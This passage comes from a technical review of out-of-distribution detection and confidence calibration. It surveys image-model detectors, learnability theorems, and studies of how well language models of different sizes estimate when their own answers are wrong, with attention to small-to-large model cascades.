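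Li and colleagues show why with an example that uses a single feature. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centered on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that ranks inputs by their closeness to 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that always treats lower values as more familiar describes the familiar data poorly but has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the unfamiliar inputs were centered on −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the first's would stay at 85.5%.

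Li and colleagues call the missing-feature error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. Their oracle is linear and uses only the network's last layer of features, so a detector with a curved boundary or access to earlier layers might make fewer errors. The oracle's error estimates what the features lack, but it is not a strict lower bound on the error of every possible detector.

### What remains in the largest model

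Li and colleagues repeated the test on 12 models, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to the largest DINOv2, trained on 142 million images. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set drawn from ImageNet-21k classes that don't overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. The oracle improved very slowly as the models grew, and its error was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2. The best of six real detectors performed well below the oracle, and selecting the right directions would again have closed much of that gap.

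With the softmax score, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83.2% for ResNet-18 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2, which still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. The 12 models also differ in architecture, training method and data, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

In a wider comparison of 54 models, the softmax score's AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy, up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, models with similar accuracy differed much more in detection, and their pretraining data mattered more. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that scale improves detection without removing its basic faults. However, the comparison has no oracle, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from missing features.

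### Why disagreement between models can disappear

Some detectors look for disagreement instead of low confidence. A Bayesian method keeps a range of plausible parameter settings, and an ensemble approximates this by training several networks separately. If the networks disagree about an input, the training data may not have settled how to treat it. The total uncertainty about the label $Y$ splits into two parts:

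$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x,\Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x,\Theta))\big] + \mathcal{I}(Y;\Theta)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the parameters and $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much those predictions differ.

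Suppose one network gives a fox a 99% chance of being a cat and another gives it a 99% chance of being a dog. The average of their predictions is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement. If both networks gave 99% to "dog", the disagreement would be zero, and a detector that relies on disagreement would not flag the fox.

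Li and colleagues argue that more training data makes the plausible parameter settings more likely to agree on unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, only one setting would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement on any input, including a photograph of a fox. They tested this with a Bayesian linear layer on top of ResNet-18 features, trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, detection got worse, and its accuracy approached that of a single ordinary model.

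The argument assumes that the familiar data determine the parameters. This is reasonable for a linear layer on fixed features, but a deep network may have many parameter settings that give the same outputs for every cat and dog but different outputs for foxes. More data would not necessarily remove those differences.

Disagreement can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) grouped networks into sub-ensembles and measured disagreement between the groups' averages. Larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement was worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The paper found similar patterns in wide networks, which may behave somewhat like ensembles themselves. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) likewise describes epistemic uncertainty as commonly lost when network capacity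 grows. A larger model can therefore have better features while disagreement between copies of it becomes less informative.

### When detection is possible at all

Learning theorists have asked a more general question: can any algorithm that sees only familiar examples learn to detect unfamiliar ones? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define a problem as a set of possible pairs, each made of a familiar and an unfamiliar distribution. The problem is learnable if a single algorithm $\mathbf{A}$ satisfies

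$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(\mathbf{A}(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every pair $D$. $S$ is a sample of $n$ familiar examples, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from, and $R_D$ is a rule's expected error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ has to shrink to zero as $n$ grows. In words, enough familiar examples must bring the algorithm as close as desired to the best available rule, whichever pair it faces.

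Out-of-distribution detection is unlearnable for any non-trivial set of rules if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be any pair. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either distribution. Suppose a pet door's camera sometimes takes the same grainy picture of a husky and a wolf. Whether the door should open depends on how often wolves visit, which can't be learned from photographs of pets. Fang and colleagues prove that, for neural networks with one familiar class, a single overlapping pair of distributions makes the problem unlearnable when the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown.

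Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that some architecture makes every non-overlapping pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, although a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions. With one familiar class, the network must also be able to represent almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. This is a formal argument for large models, and once an architecture is big enough, every deeper or wider one also qualifies. However, the required capacity is far beyond that of any real network, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training would find the right rule.

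Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples is enough for every pair, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the pair. They place no limit on the set of rules:

| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
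|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known width | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and the familiar data occupy a convex region | No | No |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The two convex rows apply to inputs with at least two dimensions. "Smooth" means that the density changes at no more than a known rate.

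When the width of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, a simple algorithm can accept only inputs closer than that width to a familiar example. This rejects every unfamiliar input and, with enough examples, accepts nearly all familiar ones. Far-OOD detection is therefore possible in principle. The row on smooth densities shows that some near-OOD detection is also possible, a case that Fang and colleagues had left open.

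Without such assumptions, even a very simple set of rules can fail. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues with a set of rules that each accept all but one point on a line segment. Familiar examples never show which point is the exception. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if half of the inputs are unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% on some pair of non-overlapping familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

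These theorems concern the worst pair in a set, so they don't predict the AUROC for a particular pet door. Their assumptions can hold in a network's features even if they fail for raw pixels, and a better backbone may create a gap that a simple detector can use. A poor backbone can remove such a gap. Photographs of cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, but their features overlapped in the three-class network, and a detector that received only those features could not recover the difference.

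### Detection can get worse before it gets better

The learnability theorems don't describe what happens as an ordinary network grows. *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues, 2024) studies this question. In double descent, as a model grows, its error falls, rises to a peak when the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again.

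Their theorem covers a two-class classifier fitted by least squares to Gaussian data with noisy labels. It measures how far the classifier's confidence is from the ideal, which is high on familiar inputs and 50% on unfamiliar ones. With $n$ training examples and $p$ features in use, the theorem bounds this error above and below by multiples of an expression in which the noise is multiplied by

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \quad \text{if } p \le n-2, \qquad\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \quad \text{if } p \ge n+2$$

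With 100 examples, the multiplier rises from about 1 at 50 features to 10 at 90 features and 98 at 98 features. The error is infinite when $p$ is within one of $n$. Beyond that, the multiplier falls to 11 at 110 features and about 1 at 200. Near the peak, fitting the noisy labels exactly takes extreme weights, which make the classifier's confidence unreliable on any input.

Ben Ammar and colleagues then trained four kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10 at many widths, keeping the depth fixed. They assigned wrong labels to 20% of the training images to make the effect visible. The table compares the best width below the peak with the largest width tested, using CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The figures are AUROCs:

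| Network | Softmax, narrow | Softmax, widest | Largest logit, narrow | Largest logit, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block convolutional | 74.3% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| Swin | 61.9% | 65.4% | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 65.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 66.7% |

All four networks showed double descent, though feature-based scores sometimes did not. The widest version of a network was not always the best detector, and for the ViT, whether it was best depended on the score. Accuracy was a poor predictor of whether extra width improved detection. The widest ViT was about 11% less accurate than the narrow one in relative terms, but it detected unfamiliar images better with six of the seven scores. A better predictor was how tightly the features of each class clustered around their average, compared with the distance between classes.

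These results suggest that detection may not improve steadily with model size. They are weaker evidence about pretrained models, because every network tested was trained only on CIFAR images, many of which had wrong labels.

### How far the objections reach

Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. A model that has learned to distinguish thousands of classes is more likely to have a feature that separates a fox from a dog. They saw the largest improvement in models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which was also the source of their unfamiliar images. Those models' AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed, so part of the gain probably came from having seen similar images during pretraining.

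Their argument is also strongest for networks trained only on the familiar classes. Training without labels does not reward a backbone for ignoring the difference between foxes and dogs, which is consistent with the high scores that Barkley and colleagues obtained with large frozen models. Barkley and colleagues did not establish whether simple detectors would do as well on harder shifts, and the error that remained with DINOv2, which was also trained without labels, suggests that they may not.

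A classifier could instead have an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on raccoons might therefore help the pet door reject foxes, but it wouldn't guarantee that it rejects a football.

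Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents to a test that treated memos as out-of-distribution even though the model had trained on them. With memos removed from the training data, the same detector scored 91.1%.

Correcting the benchmark did not remove the gap between real detectors and an oracle, a classifier given labeled examples of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Balachandran measured how features changed when parts of a network were switched off. Across 19 corrected settings, the oracle used these measurements to separate the two groups with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such labels matched it. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the oracle scored 88.2% and the detectors scored between 51% and 60%. This supports Li and colleagues'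 claim that a network can contain a useful distinction that its detector can't find.

### Errors a student shares and errors of its own

A distilled student shares several of these limits with its teacher. If the two distributions produce identical inputs, neither model can separate them. Designers of a detector for either model cannot know in advance which features will matter for the next unfamiliar input. And if the teacher classifies foxes as dogs with high confidence, a student trained on the teacher's answers to photographs of foxes will learn the same mistake. Deferring these inputs to the teacher would not correct the mistake.

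The student's additional errors come mainly from distinctions that the teacher's features contain and the student's lack. An engineer could estimate this loss by running the oracle test on both models with the same images. If the oracle scored 95% with the teacher's features and 85% with the student's, a better detector would be unlikely to recover the ten-point difference, and the student would need better features. If the oracle scored 95% with both but the student's detector did worse, the student's features would already contain the distinction, and a better scoring function might be enough.

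How much the student loses should depend on what it has to imitate. A student that copies only the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" on photographs of pets needs to learn little about foxes, just as the three-class network needed to learn little about dogs. A student that copies the teacher's features, or its probabilities for thousands of species, has to preserve more. Meta used this second kind of imitation to distill the base-size DINOv2 from the largest one. Li and colleagues found that, on images of textures, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 53.5% for the student and 48.0% for the teacher.

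## Whether larger language models know better when they are wrong

A language model's features can be used to detect unfamiliar text, but a cascade also has to detect wrong answers. Unfamiliarity and error don't always coincide, because a model can correctly answer a new kind of question or repeat a common misconception about a familiar subject.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied two ways for a model to evaluate itself. In the first, P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. In the second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model is trained to predict whether it can answer a question, without reference to any particular answer.

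P(True), a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct, improved as the models grew, and larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, would suit a cascade because the small model could pass a question to the larger one before generating an answer. But P(IK) generalized only partly to new tasks and was poorly calibrated on them.

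### Confidence that small models state in words

Many services return only a model's text, without its probabilities, so the simplest way to measure its confidence is to ask for a number. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen first repaired TruthfulQA, because the correct option came first in all 817 questions and a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%.

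The AUROCs are for ranking right answers above wrong ones:

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 49.7% | 52.2% | 22.4% | 63.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 21.0% | 49.2% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 22.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 38.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 4.3% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 21.1% | 58.1% |
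| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 2.3% | 65.5% | 78.5% | 12.9% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 54.6% | 53.1% | 24.8% | 53.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 24.0% | 53.3% | 41.6% | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 16.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 68.7% | 51.6% | 23.7% | 67.5% | 48.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 22.4% | 54.4% | 41.2% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 6.8% | 50.9% | 67.1% | 26.2% | 64.0% |

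Expected calibration error (ECE) fell at almost every step up in model size, but the larger models did not state lower confidence. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. Calibration improved because accuracy rose toward this nearly constant confidence. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of almost 64% if it were as accurate on ARC as Llama 3.2 1B, and less than 1% if it were as accurate as Gemma 3 12B.

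The models' stated confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. Below 2 billion parameters, every AUROC was close to 50%, and the best result at any size was 65.5%. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its confidence barely distinguished those answers from its mistakes. AUROC improved with size in the Qwen2.5 family but hardly at all in the Llama family. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models of 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all three had AUROCs of 54% to 58% on TruthfulQA. Part of the larger model's advantage on that benchmark may therefore depend on the wording.

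### Why rescaling confidence can't improve the ranking

Engineers can correct a model's calibration after training by rescaling its confidence scores. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence $c$ by a constant $T$. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{temp}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \hat{c}_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

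The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose a model's confidence is always 90% but it is right only 25% of the time. With $T = 100$, temperature scaling reduces the confidence to 50.5%, and no value of $T$ can reduce it below 50%. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -3.3$ reduces it to 25%. Shen saw the same difference with Gemma 3 1B on ARC, where temperature scaling cut the ECE from 68.7% to 26.2% and Platt scaling cut it to 3.0%.

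Neither method changed that model's AUROC of 51.6%. Shen proves that they can't, because both are strictly increasing functions (for Platt scaling, when $a$ is positive). If one answer had a higher confidence than another before rescaling, it still does afterward. Any threshold on the new scores therefore keeps the same answers as some threshold on the old ones. Rescaling can make about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 right, but it can't help a cascade find more wrong answers.

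### Certified thresholds

An error rate measured on a small sample can be low by luck. Shen's procedure accounts for this with a set of 200 labeled questions. For each of $m$ candidate thresholds, it counts the $n$ answers that the threshold keeps and the $k$ errors among them. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate $R$:

$$R \le \text{BetaInv}\!\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{m};\; k+1,\; n-k\right)$$

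BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and Shen sets $\delta$ to 0.05. Dividing $\delta$ by $m$ accounts for the procedure choosing among $m$ thresholds. The procedure selects the lowest threshold whose bound is within the permitted error rate, and if there is none, the model defers every question. These guarantees are demanding, since with 20 candidate thresholds, even 50 kept answers with no errors give a bound of 11.3%.

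With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set got a certified threshold. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.8% of the questions and got 8.1% of those wrong, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 93.3% and got 10.8% of those wrong. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43.6% and got 14.2% of those wrong. No model got a certified threshold with a limit of 10%.

The ARC certificates mostly reflect the model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B deferred only 0.2% of the ARC questions, and its error rate would have been 8.2% if it had answered them all. Its confidence was more useful on TruthfulQA, where deferring 56.4% of the questions cut its error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

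The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the 200 labeled ones. To see what happens when they don't, Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error limit on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. In a second version of this test, Shen first fitted a separate temperature for each task, which requires labeled questions from the new task.

| Model | Answered | Wrong | Answered, after correction | Wrong, after correction |
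|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0.0% | n/a |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the limit without correction. The correction brought Gemma 3 12B close to 20%, but only by deferring about two-thirds of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B did no better with the threshold than if it had answered everything, because its wrong answers had much the same confidence as its right ones.

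### Calibration when accuracy is not the cause

Shen's finding that calibration improves mainly through accuracy also holds for confidence computed from probabilities. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) inserted different candidate answers into statements of fact, such as where a person died, and compared the probabilities models gave the completed sentences. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the 12-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 53.9%, and calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE whose bins each hold the same number of predictions, fell from 39.5% to 19.3%. More accurate models had lower calibration error, which Kissling and colleagues found concerning because it suggests that confidence itself had not become much better aligned with the facts.

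Averaging confidence over five phrasings of each fact removed the calibration advantage of larger models in one family. A phrasing that produced a different answer counted as zero, so an answer that won under only two phrasings could score at most 0.4. For Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, calibration error was 17.0%, 12.9% and 8.6% with a single phrasing. With five phrasings it was 3.6%, 3.9% and 4.8%, which made the smallest model slightly the best calibrated. The method requires five evaluations per question.

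In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built a test, LifeEval, in which accuracy hardly varies between models. A model is given a person's sex and current age. It guesses their age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables give the true probability. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%.

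Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 53.8%, but Pro had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5% and Flash 9.8%. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model had the higher ECE, at 18.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 14.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy was about five points higher, but its average confidence was 12 points higher.

The Gemini comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the study classes Pro as a reasoning model and Flash as a chat model. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the six chat models. The reasoning models' confidence also adjusted better to difficulty. If a model's confidence did not change with difficulty, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for every point of difficulty. The increase was 0.94 points for the smaller Llama, 0.87 for the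 larger one and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A roughly ninefold increase in size therefore did little to make Llama less confident on harder questions.

### Reading probabilities instead of asking for a number

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, got better results from small models than Shen did. In most of their methods, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compute confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than from a number the model writes. In some, the model first compares its answer with others it has generated, or is given the option "none of the above". The table shows the best AUROC among nine methods. MMLU covers academic subjects, and MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams.

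| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4B) | 73.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 61.8% | 71.9% | 73.6% |

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to evaluate its own answers is largely independent of its size. The smallest model had the best result on MMLU and nearly the best on MedMCQA. But it was clearly the worst on TruthfulQA, where misconceptions make wrong answers attractive.

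The study's design weakens this conclusion. All five models come from different families or releases, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. Which of the nine methods works best also varies between models, and an engineer would need labeled questions to find out. When GPT-OSS-120B judged a single answer using P(True), its AUROC was only 50% to 51% on all three datasets, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 66% to 73%. The smaller model could have done better because the prompt suited it better.

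Two models with equal AUROCs can also differ in usefulness. Suppose a threshold keeps half of each model's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. On 200 medical questions, a model with 45% accuracy, about that of GPT-4.1, would keep 45 right answers and 22 wrong ones. A smaller model with 20% accuracy, about that of Ministral, would keep 20 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so most of the answers it kept would be wrong.

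How confidence is measured explains some of the difference from Shen's results. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) used degraded images to test models that answer questions about pictures. A larger model raised the AUROC of the average token probability from 80% to 98% but barely improved stated confidence, so the paper advises against using stated confidence to decide when to defer, at any model size.

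Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, cut the AUROC from 95% to 80% but barely reduced accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy after quantizing a cascade's small model would miss this drop. Shen's models were all quantized too, which may have contributed to their poor results.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence across eleven language models, whose known sizes ranged from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. The confidence estimates improved only mildly with size, and the trend often depended on the method and the model. Even within one model family, a larger model is not always better. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), the smaller E4B version of Gemma 4 had a higher AUROC than the 12-billion-parameter version.

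Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when a model gives a different answer to the same question. For most methods it hardly did, which suggests that they partly measure how hard the question is. In a simulation where questions vary evenly from certain success to certain failure, a score that depends only on difficulty has an AUROC of 83%, although it contains no information about the answer. Such a score could still work well in a cascade, which should defer hard questions, but it would not help choose between two answers to the same question.

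### Reading confidence from inside the network

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method similar to P(IK), in which a much smaller network is trained to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly from the model's features as it processes the question. Features from the middle or later-middle layers worked better than those from the last layer, which mainly serve to choose the next word. For Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, the method reached AUROCs of 82% to 87% with only the question as input, and 87% to 94% when the answer was included.

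Shen reported an AUROC of only 58% for Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence. The questions were different, but the gap suggests that the model's features contain far more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. Using this information requires access to the features and thousands of labeled answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues also say that their method can't detect errors that a model learned from false statements in its training data.

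They expected the method to work better in larger models and tested this with Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. AUROC rose with size on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but stayed flat on WebQuestions, which asks about people, places and other entities. A second measure, which averages accuracy as the system rejects more and more uncertain answers, improved on both datasets. That measure also rises when the model gets more questions right, so AUROC is the better evidence here.

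The ranking held up fairly well on new data. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another, with only the question as input, most AUROCs were between 72% and 88%. This is consistent with Shen's finding that thresholds don't transfer, because a detector can rank answers well on a new task even if the old threshold accepts far too many wrong ones.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) used small models to check text written by other models. Each small model read a source document and an answer, and a classifier used the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer contained unsupported claims. Across seven models from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged only from 81.4% to 83.7%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly outperformed one with 8 billion.

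Some of the classifier's inputs, such as the score from a separate hallucination detector, did not depend on the model that read the text, and these may have narrowed the differences between models. The task is also easier in one respect, because the source document contains the facts. A small model might detect that an answer contradicts a document but still fail to detect errors in answers it produces from memory.

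### Is it easier to know your limits when you know less?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, argues that a small model can know its limits more easily than a large one because it knows less. For example, a model that knows no Finnish can decline every question in Finnish, while one that knows some Finnish has the harder task of judging each question separately.

The argument is about what a small model could do, but ordinary models often fail to do it. Llama 3.2 1B performed about as well as random guessing on Shen's questions, so a well-calibrated confidence would have been around 25%, but its median confidence was at least 80%.

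Tests that let a model decline to answer give a more direct check. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The second-to-last column shows the share of questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it did not get right.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, out of those not right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
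| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 7.9% | 57.0% | 88% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 6.2% | 73.5% | 92% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 93% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 18.8% | 75.6% | 80% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 21.2% | 74.0% | 78% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 33.3% | 61.2% | 65% | 79.9% |

The three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters declined more often than the OpenAI models, as the argument predicts. But they declined at most a third of the questions, even though they answered only about 5% correctly. Among the OpenAI models, the result was the opposite of the prediction, since GPT-4o-mini declined slightly less often than GPT-4o despite getting only about a quarter as many questions right. Companies train their models to decline in different circumstances, so the small models' higher rates may not be due to their size.

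A high rate of declining doesn't show that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, reports a "hallucination rate" using the same ratio as the column above. On a 2026 version of its leaderboard, a model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, regardless of how many answers it knew. The benchmark's net score corrects for this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a model that always declines gets a net score of zero.

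Both benchmarks use questions that have answers, so they test whether a model can recognize a gap in its knowledge, not whether it can recognize that a question has no answer, such as one based on a false premise.

### Flagship models and their siblings

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it gave relatively few wrong answers, while its closest rivals did well mainly by getting more questions right. By October 2026, the best score was 54 on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

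In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, answered the most questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46 was below the 48 of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or 69% of those it did not get right. Opus answered at most 66% correctly, so it answered at most 18% wrongly, or 53% of those it did not get right, and declined to answer the rest more often than Fable did.

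The Gemini 4 models show that a model can also decline too many questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score was at most 46, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

A small pilot gives mixed evidence on whether the larger models in a family are better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones. The pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), tested several OpenAI models on 108 medical questions each. AUROC for this ranking was 91.9% for GPT-5 and 64.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which would be a serious disadvantage if the smaller model had to decide when to consult the larger one. In the previous generation, however, GPT-4.1-nano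 scored 87.3% and the larger GPT-4.1-mini 78.6%. The newer GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC could not be calculated. Its average confidence was only 78.6%, so a cascade that required 90% would have passed many questions it had answered correctly to another model.

### Post-training and size

Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text, called a base model, into an assistant that follows instructions. Because most of the models above had gone through it, their results mix its effects with those of size. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing six models before and after post-training, with a small and a large one from each of three families. The figures are ECEs on MMLU, computed from the probabilities of the four answer options:

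| Model | Base | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Among the base models, size made almost no difference to calibration for Llama and Qwen3, and the larger Gemma 3 was worse calibrated than the smaller one. Post-training worsened calibration in all six models, especially the smaller ones. Afterward, the larger model had the lower ECE in every family, by 6 to 18 points. Much of the calibration advantage of large assistants may therefore come from how they respond to post-training. The chat format explained only a little of the increase in ECE, which averaged 15.8 points with the format and 13.1 without it.

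Post-trained models are also biased toward their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident it was in the answer, as a percentage. Confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Size had no consistent effect on this bias. It was larger in the bigger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models but smaller in the bigger Llama model.

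A cascade could reduce the bias by moving its small model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence score. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 18 points on average, but it may not improve how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

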